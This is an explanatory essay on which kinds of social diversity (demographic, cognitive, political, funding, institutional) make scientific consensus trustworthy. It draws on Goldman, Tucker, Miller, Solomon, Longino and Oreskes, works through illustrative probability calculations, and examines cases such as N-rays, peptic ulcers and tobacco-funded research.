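# Which kinds of social diversity make scientific agreement trustworthy

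## When does agreement among scientists count as evidence?

A scientific consensus is a broad agreement among the researchers in a field. Governments, courts and ordinary readers rely on consensus when they cannot judge the research themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, exists partly to set out what climate scientists accept. But scientists may agree because the evidence led each of them to the same conclusion, or because of a shared bias, which is an influence unrelated to the truth that pushes many members of a group toward the same view.

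Philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, have proposed that outsiders can partly tell these causes apart by looking at who agrees. On this view, agreement deserves more trust when the people who agree are socially diverse, meaning that they differ in background, values, politics, funding or institutional position. The proposal has critics, and it bears on current disputes, including whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable lasting disaster.

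The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), starts from a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice cannot check most of the premises in their arguments and is badly placed to judge whether those premises support the conclusions. Watching a debate helps a little, since one expert may keep answering objections that the other cannot, but a well-coached speaker can look better informed than a better scientist. So the novice turns to what other experts think, what credentials each expert has, who has a stake in the answer, and whose past claims turned out to be right.

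In *Trust of Science as a Public Collective Good*, Slater and Scholfield (2022) argue that on matters such as vaccines and climate change, it is more plausible to trust a scientific consensus than an individual scientist. Some scientists are incompetent or dishonest, and few outsiders can tell which ones. Scientists also compete and criticise one another, so agreement is hard to reach and therefore counts as evidence when they do reach it. Slater and Scholfield add that hardly anyone inspects a consensus directly. People hear of it from an academy or a book, so they still have to trust somebody. Much of the public also knows too little about how scientists work together to see why their agreement should matter.

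Scientists may also appear to agree when they do not. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller recounts how the leading geneticists who drafted a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation disagreed sharply about safe doses and hid their disagreement. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

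### Why a head count is not enough

The classic argument for relying on majority opinion comes from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. His jury theorem states, roughly, that a large group voting by majority will almost certainly answer a yes-or-no question correctly if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and the members err independently. In the survey *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller finds it unclear which real cases meet those conditions, or how anyone would check.

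Goldman's best-known example shows what goes wrong when independence fails. A guru has slavish followers who believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion gains no further evidence from hearing a thousand followers repeat it, even though the followers are exactly as reliable as he is, since their opinions always match his. Similarly, a fourth person who repeats a rumour gives us no more reason to believe it if all four picked it up uncritically.

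Goldman turns this into a rule. Suppose expert X has endorsed a claim H, and now expert Y endorses it too. Y's opinion adds weight only if

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) > P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false).

Once X has endorsed a claim, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If Y always follows X, both probabilities are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims.

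Y can meet the condition by running a separate experiment, or by listening to X's reasons, looking for flaws that X never considered, and agreeing only after finding none. In both cases Y might have caught X's mistake. The general term for this is evidential independence, which is the degree to which people reached a conclusion by different routes, so that one error would not mislead them all.

Miller objects that the rule fits science poorly. Researchers argue with one another, divide up the work and rely on each other's results. This makes their opinions depend on one another, but most people think it also improves their conclusions. The objection is fair against anyone who wants scientists to work in isolation, but Goldman's inequality does not require isolation. A colleague who has listened and criticised satisfies it. An outsider, however, may struggle to tell a critical listener from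 a deferential one, because both may sign the same statement.

So a small group's agreement can count for more as evidence than a large group's. Goldman writes that if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to switch sides. Professional scientists can behave like followers too. Early in the twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, called N-rays, that did not exist. Several other French physicists then reported seeing it. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén attributes the wide acceptance of N-rays in France to Blondlot's standing.

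People do not seem to discount agreement unprompted when its sources are not independent. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a "false consensus" as in a true one that came from independent primary sources.

### Ten experts and one bias

Suppose ten experts each endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real field. Each expert is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true, so one endorsement should double a listener's odds that it is true. Ten independent endorsements should double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024. If all ten experts copied a single source, their endorsements together should only double the odds.

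Now let the ten be independent, except for a small chance *b* that a shared bias makes all of them endorse the claim whether or not it is true. The ratio becomes

(*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.8¹⁰) / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.4¹⁰).

| How the ten reach their view | Chance that all ten endorse a true claim | Chance that all ten endorse a false claim | Ratio in favour of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.7% | 0.01% | 1,024 to 1 |
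| By copying one source | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 |
| Independently, with a 10% chance of a shared bias | 19.7% | 10.0% | about 2 to 1 |
| Independently, with a 1% chance of a shared bias | 11.6% | 1.0% | about 11.5 to 1 |

A 10% chance of bias cancels nearly all the evidence that nine extra experts had added. As the false-claim column shows, ten independent experts will all endorse a false claim only about once in 10,000 times, whereas bias is present one time in ten. When all ten do endorse a false claim, bias is therefore almost always the reason. For a listener who began with even odds on the claim, hearing all ten endorse it raises the chance that bias was present from 10% to about 67%.

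Finding better experts doesn't help much either. While the 10% chance remains, the ratio cannot rise above 10 to 1 however good they are, because all ten will still endorse a false claim at least 10% of the time.

Adding experts who agree can even weaken the evidence. With a 1% chance of bias, the ratio peaks at about 19 to 1 with six experts, then falls to 11.5 with ten and near 2 with twenty. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. They took eyewitness error rates from earlier experiments and added a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly, in which case 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. With a 1% chance of a bad line-up and initially even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even when the chance of a bad line-up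 was only one in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

A dissenting expert can then strengthen the evidence for a claim. If nine of the ten experts endorse the claim and one rejects it, the ratio is about 171 to 1, compared with 11.5 to 1 when all ten endorse it and the chance of bias is 1%. This bias would have made all ten endorse the claim, so a dissent rules it out. The political scientist Torun Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, uses this reasoning to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant whom every judge voted to convict went free. A ruler who could coerce the judges would have obtained a unanimous verdict, so a lone dissenter was a sign that the court had been free.

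Dellsén applies a similar argument to science. In one of his examples, a layperson thinks there is a 1% chance that nearly all the remaining experts simply joined the majority once it had formed. Agreement among 95 of 100 experts is then stronger evidence for a theory than agreement among all 100, which is about as strong as agreement among 86. He suggests that the 97% agreement on human-caused global warming, as measured in the abstracts of climate papers, is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% would be. He excludes settled questions, such as whether bacteria cause tuberculosis, where nobody has much reason to think scientists might be wrong.

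This argument holds only if the bias affects everyone, or nearly everyone. If a bias swayed nine experts in ten, the dissenter would remain and the 171 to 1 figure would be misleading. Dewan concedes that, in courts, treating unanimity as suspicious does not protect against a ruler who packs the bench with a loyal majority and lets the minority object. A few dissenters are therefore weak reassurance about a field in which most people share one employer or one political outlook.

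### Kinds of diversity

An outsider cannot observe how likely experts are to share a bias, but can often find out who the experts are. Knowing how diverse they are may therefore help the outsider judge that likelihood, though "diversity" can mean several things.

Demographic diversity means differences in traits such as gender, ethnicity, class, age or nationality. For example, a panel that agrees on a question about sex differences is demographically diverse if it includes both men and women. Cognitive diversity means differences in assumptions, methods, information or ways of solving problems. Toxicologists, who test a chemical on animals, and epidemiologists, who look for illness among people exposed to it, differ cognitively even if they are all the same gender, age and nationality.

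Political diversity means differences in political outlook and the moral values that go with it, as when liberal and conservative economists arrive at the same estimate of how a minimum wage affects employment. Funding diversity means differences in who funds the scientists. For example, some of those who find a drug safe may take money from its maker while others live on public grants. Institutional diversity concerns where people work and whom they answer to, as when staff of a company, a university and a government regulator all accept a result. A group can have institutional diversity without funding diversity, since one company may pay for research at all three.

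One kind of diversity does not automatically substitute for another. Ten toxicologists of ten nationalities who all work for one chemical manufacturer are diverse in nationality, but their employer could still bias all of them. An outsider can better judge scientists' agreement by asking which bias there is reason to fear and whether the scientists who agree differ in that respect.

Cognitive diversity matters especially here because differences in assumptions and methods directly affect whether one error would mislead everyone. These differences are hard to see from outside, so people often use a visible trait as a proxy, such as taking a mix of men and women to indicate a mix of assumptions. Miller goes further and makes social diversity a separate condition, alongside varied evidence and shared standards, for what he calls a knowledge-based consensus, one best explained by the group's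 knowing what it agrees on.

### Three routes from diversity to better agreement

In *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (2024), the sociologist Tay Jeong classifies arguments for diversity by how diversity is supposed to work. Jeong writes about feminist philosophy of science, where the case for including women and minorities has had the most attention, but much of the classification also applies to politics and money.

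One route is to disperse biases. No scientist is free of political, financial or personal motives, so a group should include people whose motives differ enough that no single motive can produce a consensus. In the ten-expert example, this lowers *b*, and a drop from 10% to 1% raises the ratio from about 2 to 11.5, even if none of the experts gets any better. This works only if the motives favor different answers to the question at hand.

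Diversity may also widen what Jeong calls a group's scope of resources, which includes its assumptions and data. Different assumptions help because an assumption that everyone in a field shares is hard for any of them to notice. Jeong's example for data is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who identified and eventually explained things that European and American economists had left unexplained, because he could collect data on Argentina and wanted to. A view that survives in a mixed group has faced more tests, provided that the group listens to its newcomers.

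In the calculation, wider resources make each expert a better judge, and the gain depends on which errors they reduce. If the chance of a shared bias stays at 10%, reducing the probability that each expert endorses a false claim from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the ratio only from 1.96 to 1.97. Increasing the probability that each expert recognises a true claim from 0.8 to 0.95 raises it to 6.4. The larger benefit is that new assumptions and data may remove the shared bias itself. Jeong notes that the connection also runs the other way, since historians who share a nationalist motive may overlook relics that go against national pride.

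The remaining possibility is that diversity helps by bringing in people who are better placed to know. Some feminist philosophers hold that members of marginalised groups can come to see things that members of dominant groups miss. Jeong points out that, in its strong form, this is an argument about ability. If it is right, a group improves by recruiting more such people, whether or not that makes it more mixed. An outsider should then trust a uniform group of well-placed people more than a varied group of badly placed ones, whereas on the dispersion argument the varied group deserves more trust.

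Jeong also mentions a less discussed way that demographic diversity could make agreement more trustworthy, even where gender or nationality is a poor proxy for how people reason. Members of a demographically uniform group may grow complacent and let weak claims pass, while being in a mixed group may prompt them to explain and criticise more.

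## Why is agreement among unlike people harder to explain by bias?

An outsider who cannot judge the science behind a consensus can still ask what caused it. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In Miller's example, someone hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese in the cupboard and sees a mousehole underneath. They can conclude that there is a mouse without seeing it, because nothing else explains the signs as well. With a consensus, the outsider has to explain why these particular people accept the claim. They may know that it is true, or something else may have led them to agree.

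Most biases affect only certain people. Fear of a dictator can explain agreement among people he could punish, and company money can explain agreement among people who receive it. If people whom the dictator can't punish and the company doesn't pay also agree, neither bias explains the whole group's agreement. Explaining it by bias would then require several biases that happen to favour the same answer.

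In the ten-expert example, a 10% chance of one shared bias cut the ratio in favour of truth from 1,024 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Suppose instead that five of the experts work in industry and five for a regulator, and that each group has an independent 10% chance of a bias. Each expert is as likely to be biased as before, but swaying all ten now requires both biases at once. That happens only 1% of the time, and the ratio rises to 13 to 1. With five such groups of two, it rises to about 163 to 1.

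### Tucker's comparison with an experiment

In the chapter *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* of *Our Knowledge of the Past*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2004) argues that a consensus indicates knowledge when the group that reaches it is uncoerced, heterogeneous and sufficiently large. He does not think academic credentials settle who is likely to know about history, because universities have given way to political threats, money and the common interests of their members. His most extreme example is the German academic system under the Nazis.

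Coercion is the easiest of these to understand. Soviet scientists who did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked the Gulag, so their agreement with him was not evidence that he was right.

Agreement among unlike people is harder to explain by bias mainly because they are less likely to share a source of bias. Tucker requires a group to be "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no part of it shares an extraneous property, such as an ideology, an interest or a boss, that could explain why its members agree. As Miller reports, Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If the patients who recover differ in age, diet and hospital, and have only a new drug in common, the drug probably helped them. Similarly, if the people who accept a claim share nothing relevant except their knowledge of the subject, that knowledge is probably why they accept it.

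An experiment also needs a comparison group, and Tucker uses dissenters as one. As quoted by the blogger Neil Godfrey in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025), Tucker writes that dissent does not undermine a consensus if the dissenters are similar enough for a particular bias to explain their view. People who accept Darwinian evolution include secular people and believers of many faiths. Creationists, he writes, are all biblical fundamentalists and almost all American Protestants. Yet many American Protestants accept evolution, so creationism is explained by reading Genesis literally rather than by being an American Protestant. Many Muslims are also creationists, so the group is less uniform than Tucker describes, but they too have religious reasons to reject evolution.

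The group must be large because a few people may agree by accident or have ties that outsiders cannot see. Tucker imagines four scientists who agree about a problem that nobody else studies. They could be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. He thinks hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough. When only a handful of people understand a topic, they may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell from their agreement alone and has to follow their reasoning.

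In Tucker's own field, Marxist and liberal historians may agree on what happened in the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, and on its causes and effects, while one calls it progress and another paternalism. Tucker counts what they agree on as knowledge and the rest as interpretation. A review of *Our Knowledge of the Past* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this division too sharp. If values also affect what historians accept as fact, some of their agreement may come from values that Marxists and liberals share, and including both groups would not reveal this.

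Miller thinks Tucker's account improves on Goldman's because it looks at groups rather than individuals. Toxicologists can rely freely on one another's results, provided toxicologists as a group did not get their conclusion from the same source as everyone else. But Miller does not think a large, varied, uncoerced group is enough, and he proposes his own conditions.

### What else could explain a consensus?

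The difficulty is to say when knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, and Miller begins with the explanations that compete with it.

One of these is luck. Someone who looks at a stopped watch at the right moment gets the time right without knowing what time it is. A scientific community can be lucky in a similar way if it accepts a true theory only because nobody has thought of an alternative that would have seemed just as good.

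People may also be systematically misled, which Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), calls epistemic misfortune. The available evidence may point the wrong way, the scientists may share a prejudice, or different biases may push different scientists toward the same falsehood. This is worse than an ordinary bias because they have little chance of correcting it on their own. Miller gives a possible example from early 2020, when the experts who advised the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK. Two House of Commons committees, which Miller concedes had the benefit of hindsight, later blamed a degree of groupthink for making the country less open than it should have been to what other countries were doing.

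People may also knowingly agree for reasons unconnected with whether the claim is true. In Miller's account, a group has a consensus when its members let a claim stand as their common position, which they can do while privately doubting it. His example is the geneticists who wrote the 1956 report on atomic radiation, whose work John Beatty studied in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). They had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose, which was a political question as well as a technical one, and they had to choose between reaching a consensus and reporting accurately how much they disagreed. Beatty found that concerns about credibility, authority and expertise shaped their choice. The published summary mentioned some differences over exact numbers but none over fundamental conclusions.

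The panel's sixteen members came from eleven institutions, so an outsider who checked only where they worked would have found them fairly diverse. But most of them were geneticists, who shared an interest in keeping physicists from taking over the subject. Physicists on the panel would have had no reason to protect the authority of genetics, though they might still have shared the geneticists' other worry, that the public could not cope with uncertainty.

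### Miller's three conditions

To exclude these explanations, Miller asks for social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence and social diversity.

Social calibration means that the people who agree share standards of evidence, formal tools and a basic picture of what they are studying. Without it, there may be no real agreement to explain. At the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, delegates from many countries endorsed a document that used terms such as "reproductive rights" and "family planning". According to one study that Miller cites, they could do so largely because each could read the terms differently. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same mathematics, so an outsider can treat only the mathematics and its predictions as what they agree on.

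Consilience is the convergence of different kinds of evidence on one conclusion. If a pattern appears under several types of microscope, it is unlikely to come from a fault in one of them. People who differ socially often bring different kinds of evidence. In the nineteenth century, for example, French physicists favoured abstract mathematics while English ones favoured mechanical models. But unlike people sometimes use the same methods and data, so Miller asks directly whether the evidence is varied.

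He asks only for apparent consilience, meaning that all the available evidence seems to support the claim and scientists do not seem to be ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. Genuine consilience would be too much to ask, because experts have several methods for weighing different kinds of evidence, and these can give different answers. Even people who use the common rule that ranks randomised trials above observational studies can reach different conclusions from the same evidence if they apply the rule differently.

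Social diversity, the remaining condition, guards against luck as well as shared bias, because a true theory is less likely to have won by default if a varied group has looked for alternatives. One objection is that science produced good theories while it excluded women and much of the world. Miller replies that his conditions can be met to different degrees. Excluding women left science with less diversity, but still some, and some of its conclusions may have deserved less confidence than people gave them.

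These conditions are meant for disputed matters. Miller wrote in 2024 that nobody needs them to trust textbook nuclear physics or to believe that insulin works for type 1 diabetes. They are more useful when a conclusion is inconvenient, when companies stand to gain or lose by it, or when political camps have taken opposite sides. Miller also compares his account with historian of science Naomi Oreskes's, which builds on Helen Longino's norms for scientific criticism and asks whether a community is diverse, self-critical and open to dissent. He had earlier objected that a good process does not guarantee a good result, but he now thinks the two approaches work together because in practice they lead people to look at much the same facts.

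### When every study has the same funder

Miller uses an imaginary case to answer whether social diversity is a separate condition or varied evidence would be enough. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies find no significant link, and laboratory studies suggest that a chemical reaction in the open air makes cigarette smoke less carcinogenic. The studies use different methods and do not seem to depend on one questionable assumption. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all of them, directly or indirectly.

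Most people would now trust the agreement less, and Miller thinks they would be right. The companies may have given leading researchers incentives to produce favourable evidence, which then persuaded the rest of the field. Many of those who agree could be honest. The claim might still be true and the studies sound, but the agreement itself no longer gives an outsider a reason to believe the claim. Miller concludes that a consensus on passive smoking should include researchers from the public and private sectors, researchers with different financial ties, and both smokers and non-smokers.

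A critic can reply that the evidence in this story was never truly varied. The methods differed, but one funder could have distorted the whole body of evidence by influencing which studies scientists ran and which results they published. The case would then be an ordinary failure of evidential independence that took a while to discover. Anyone able to check the evidence thoroughly would not need to ask who had agreed.

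According to Miller's survey, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga wants a consensus to be based on all the available evidence, judged by several criteria, with limits on how freely people can interpret it. Stegenga accepts that diverse groups tend to do better at the first two, but he does not think diversity is necessary in principle. He thinks more rigorous methods can limit interpretation, and that too much diversity makes this harder because newcomers may not accept the same standards. Miller thinks diversity is needed to limit interpretation too, because methods for weighing evidence still leave room for judgement, which depends partly on background.

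In 2024, Miller took up the critic's reply and conceded that the consilience may have been only apparent. He still called diversity, or at least noticing that it is missing, "necessary" for finding out that the studies are weaker than they look.

The 2024 version defends a weaker claim than the original argument did. The tobacco case shows that diversity adds something to *apparent* consilience, which is unsurprising, since a rich enough funder can make evidence look varied. The case does not show that diversity adds anything once the evidence really is independent. In the 2024 version, diversity is mainly a way of checking the evidence. Even for that purpose, "necessary" seems too strong, because a failed replication could expose a weak result without anyone looking at who paid for it.

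The weaker claim may still be enough for an outsider. Few people outside a field can tell whether a dozen studies are independent, but many can find out who funded them. The critic's reply matters more to scientists, who can examine the data and should not rely on a mixed list of authors instead.

### Biases that nobody expects

In the tobacco case, the obvious worries are that company money or a researcher's own smoking might affect the research. Likewise, a person's gender may affect their views about gender, so a consensus on that subject should include both men and women. Miller calls these expected influences and argues that diversity also protects against unexpected ones. The more varied the people who agree, the less likely that some influence nobody has thought of affected them all. He compares this with a randomised clinical trial, which controls both for known differences between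 patients, such as age and sex, and for unknown ones.

Comparing diversity to randomization is helpful but overstates what diversity can do. In a trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the assignment is unrelated to anything about the patients, and even traits that nobody measured tend to balance out. Scientists, however, choose their field, universities select them, and funders and journals help decide who stays. A mixture of ages and nationalities guards against an unknown influence only if that influence varies with age or nationality. If every textbook contains the same mistaken theory, Japanese and Brazilian scientists trained on those textbooks will make the same mistake.

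### What if different biases push the same way?

Tucker's argument assumes that many different biases are unlikely to lead to one conclusion. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in her book *Social Empiricism* that they often have in the history of science. As Miller explains her view, no scientist sees all the evidence, and each is also swayed by things such as training, pride, ideology or a liking for simple theories. Solomon calls all these influences "decision vectors". Sometimes they spread scientists across several theories. At other times they happen to gather nearly everyone around one theory, while a rival that also has successes gets little attention. She concludes that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all of the empirical success, which is rare.

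Tucker answers with a comparison of probabilities. Divide a group into *n* parts, each with its own bias, and write C for the consensus, K for knowledge and B₁ to Bₙ for the biases. He takes Solomon to need

P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K).

The left side is the chance that every bias leads its part of the group to the same view. With five parts and a 50% chance for each bias, the product is about 3%, and it gets smaller with every part added. Tucker therefore thinks biases could be the better explanation only if each was very likely to produce the view and knowledge was very unlikely to.

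Miller disputes both halves of this. Biases can each be strong and point the same way, and people with knowledge may fail to reach a consensus because they misunderstand or dislike one another. He adds that Tucker's product gives the chance of complete agreement, whereas a real consensus usually has a few dissenters. If 100 people each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

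That calculation is correct, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. People who are each 95% likely to accept a claim are under very strong pressure to accept it or have very good evidence for it. If each were only 70% likely to accept it, the probability that at least 90 would do so would be less than two in a million. So allowing for dissenters does not make accidental consensus likely unless the separate biases are strong.

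A better reason to doubt Tucker's product is that it treats the biases as unrelated. In the example of five industry scientists and five regulators, unrelated biases gave a ratio of 13 to 1. Suppose each group still has a 10% chance of bias, but if one is biased, the other has a 50% chance of being biased too, perhaps because regulators hope for jobs in industry. The ratio then falls to about 3.4 to 1. An outsider who assumed the two groups' biases were unrelated would trust their agreement far too much.

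Miller also argues that people with many interests and opinions are almost bound to agree on something for bad reasons. In his survey, he notes that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and he thinks this agreement lends their view no support. A defender of Tucker could reasonably answer that these leaders are not uniquely heterogeneous, since all of them defend traditional teaching. But this answer depends on noticing the common trait, which an outsider may miss.

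### The case of peptic ulcers

Miller's main historical example is the cause of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused them. A few researchers suspected bacteria but could not persuade the rest. In 1984 the Australian scientist Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, hoping to overturn the consensus. He and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria caused ulcers.

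Miller finds several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent scientist, published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and the theory's supporters had much lower standing than he did. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to support the theory, since a single course of antibiotics would replace drugs that patients had to keep taking and that were under patent until 1994.

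Other philosophers explain the case differently. Paul Thagard argues that until the mid-1980s the bacterial theory did not fit together well as an explanation. Kevin Zollman attributes the failure to the combination of scientists' extreme views and their rapid sharing of information. Miller objects that both philosophers leave out money and status without arguing that these made no difference.

He is right that they need an argument, but he needs one too, because he shows only that drug companies had a motive to prefer the acid theory, not that they affected what doctors believed. The patents that ran until 1994 also cannot explain why doctors rejected the bacterial theory in the 1950s and 1960s, since patents last roughly twenty years.

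Whether diversity would have helped, and what kind, depends on which explanation is right. If Thagard is right, doctors had a fair reason to prefer the acid theory, and a more diverse profession looking at the same evidence might well have preferred it too. If fast communication was part of the problem, as Zollman thinks, having some researchers work apart from the others might have helped, whatever their backgrounds. Money and status matter only on Miller's account, and in that case a mixture of funders and institutions could have helped.

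Even on Miller's account, this is an imperfect example of different biases that happen to agree, because Palmer's reputation and the theory about stomach acid could both influence almost any doctor who had read the literature, rather than each swaying a separate part of the profession. Tucker could say that gastroenterologists were never uniquely heterogeneous, because they shared textbooks and looked up to the same people. But that defence makes his test harder to use. In 1970, nobody would have listed the belief that bacteria cannot live in the stomach as one of the profession's biases, because it looked like something doctors knew.

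### Which differences matter?

Any group that agrees has something in common. Climate scientists all study the climate, went through long training and earn a living from research. Anyone who dislikes their conclusions can pick one of these traits and say it biased them. A defender can always find differences, since no two scientists are alike in every way. Tucker's condition is therefore of little use until someone says which traits count. Miller (2024) writes that a consensus should be diverse "in relevant ways", but he doesn't specify which ways are relevant either.

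His examples do suggest a rule. A difference between two groups matters to a claim if one group would be more likely than the other to accept the claim *even if it were false*. Smokers may be more willing than non-smokers to believe that passive smoking is harmless, so a consensus on that should include non-smokers. But smokers have no more reason than anyone else to believe that the earth has an iron core, so including smokers doesn't make geologists' agreement about it more trustworthy.

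Under this rule, both sides need evidence. A critic who points out that climate scientists depend on grants also has to show that grants reward one conclusion over another, and that scientists without grants are less likely to reach that conclusion. A defender who points to a field's many nationalities has to give some reason to think that nationality affects what people would conclude. The rule works poorly for influences that nobody suspects, as with ulcers, so there is still a case for preferring variety in general, especially in training and methods.

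People will also argue about how diverse each side is. Godfrey wrote his post with the debate over whether Jesus existed in mind. He complains that defenders of the mainstream view depict doubters as a narrow group of atheists who hate Christianity, and says that doubters include Buddhists and even some Christians. One of his readers objected that Tucker's test only moves the dispute from whether a claim is true to whether its supporters are the right kind of group. That is partly true, but the new dispute can be easier for an outsider to settle. Someone who cannot assess the ancient sources can still find out who the doubters are, and whether atheists are more likely than Christians to doubt that Jesus existed.

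## How do people of different backgrounds expose assumptions that others share?

Nearly all the scientists who agree on a claim may share an assumption, such as the belief, once common among doctors, that bacteria cannot live in the stomach. Comparing the scientists' funders and employers will not uncover it. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that science cannot do without such assumptions, and that a community finds its own mainly by listening to people who do not share them.

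### Data need background assumptions

Suppose a researcher finds that people with more of a certain hormone are more aggressive. Longino discusses cases of this kind in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. To conclude from this correlation that the hormone makes people aggressive, the researcher has to assume that hormones regulate the processes in which they appear. A colleague who assumes that aggressive behaviour raises the hormone can take the same figures as support for the opposite theory.

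The data alone do not determine which theory to accept, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that observation and experiment remain the firmest grounds for judging a theory, but that what they are evidence for depends on background assumptions. Social values can enter along with those assumptions, even when everyone is honest and measures carefully.

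Colleagues will probably question an odd assumption that only one researcher holds, but nobody will question one that everyone shares. Longino adds that criticism may even strengthen a shared assumption, because the assumption will have survived a process that catches other mistakes. She recommends inviting criticism from other communities as well, though the people who could see the problem may live far away or not have been born yet.

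### Longino's four norms

A field gains little from including people of different backgrounds if nobody listens to them. Longino therefore sets out four norms that a community should meet before its agreement counts as knowledge.

A scientific community needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, where people can challenge evidence, methods and assumptions. Otherwise objections may never get beyond private conversation. The community also needs uptake, which means that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism, so a field that publishes its critics but carries on as before does not meet this norm.

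Shared public standards determine which criticisms are relevant. They require scientists to answer objections that bear on the field's aims, and allow them to ignore the rest. Critics can also challenge the standards themselves by appealing to other standards that both sides still accept.

The remaining norm is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" equality. Scientists should not reach agreement by using political or economic power, or by shutting out people with a relevant point of view. Everyone starts with some standing to contribute, but according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, they can lose it by failing to engage with criticism. The norm does not give an untrained person the same say as a specialist on every question. Critics have asked whether it would require scientists to cultivate racist views for the sake of variety.

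Uptake of criticism is the hardest of Longino's norms for an outsider to check. People who dispute a consensus usually have answers to their critics, and Miller reports the objection from Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, Kristen Intemann and others that it is hard to tell a good answer from an evasive one. Scientists funded by tobacco companies kept producing arguments for decades, and an outsider who could judge those arguments would have little need for Longino's norms.

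Even a community that meets all four conditions can keep a mistaken assumption if everyone in it shares the mistake. Longino therefore distinguishes a narrow kind of justification, in which a claim has survived criticism from every perspective inside the community, from a broad kind that includes perspectives outside it. She also argues that scientists need not abandon an assumption merely because critics have exposed it and shown that it lacks firm support. They should hold it less confidently until someone shows that it conflicts with the data or with something else they accept.

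### Oreskes's checklist

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Naomi Oreskes turns Longino's ideas into questions a reader can ask about a scientific community. Miller quotes the list. Do its members differ in their ideas, theoretical commitments, preferred methods and personal values? Have they applied different methods and considered diverse lines of evidence? Have dissenters had ample opportunity to get their views heard and weighed? Is the community open to new information and able to criticise itself? Is it demographically diverse, for example in age, gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and country of origin?

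Oreskes changed her mind about what makes scientific consensus trustworthy. In 2007 she defended the consensus on climate change by pointing to features of the theory, such as its successful predictions and the convergence of different kinds of evidence. Miller objects that on this approach it makes no difference how many scientists agree, or who they are. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from her later book, Oreskes argues that we should trust science because scientists study the world for a living and check one another's claims. She notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change seeks geographical, national, racial and gender diversity in the teams that write its chapters.

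Most of Oreskes's questions are about how a community works, whereas Miller's three conditions are about the agreement it reaches. Similarly, whether a trial was fair is a separate question from whether the case against the defendant is strong, since a fair trial can convict an innocent person if the only witness was mistaken. Nineteenth-century chemistry would do badly on Oreskes's demographic question. But its agreement on the periodic table looks much better on Miller's approach, because chemists in rival countries accepted the table and it correctly predicted the properties of undiscovered elements.

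Oreskes's approach is more useful to someone running a scientific panel, who can still invite more critics. Someone reading the panel's report ten years later may have no record of the discussion and may have to judge the result instead.

Oreskes also looks at cases in which science went wrong. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary of her book, these include eugenics, the rejection of continental drift, the "limited energy" theory of women's health, and disputes about dental floss and about a possible link between the pill and depression. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 26*, she said there was no real consensus in any of these cases, because scientists at the time disagreed significantly.

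In 1873 the Boston physician Edward Clarke defended the limited energy theory, arguing that the body has a fixed supply of energy, so a young woman who used it for study would damage her reproductive system. He based this on seven women. Mary Putnam Jacobi, a physician who had fought for admission to medical school in Paris, sent out questionnaires about menstruation and work, analysed 268 replies, and found little support for his claim. In 1885 a survey of women college graduates found them about as healthy as other women. Jacobi's background, a political cause and the new data all favoured the same conclusion, but her case rested on the data.

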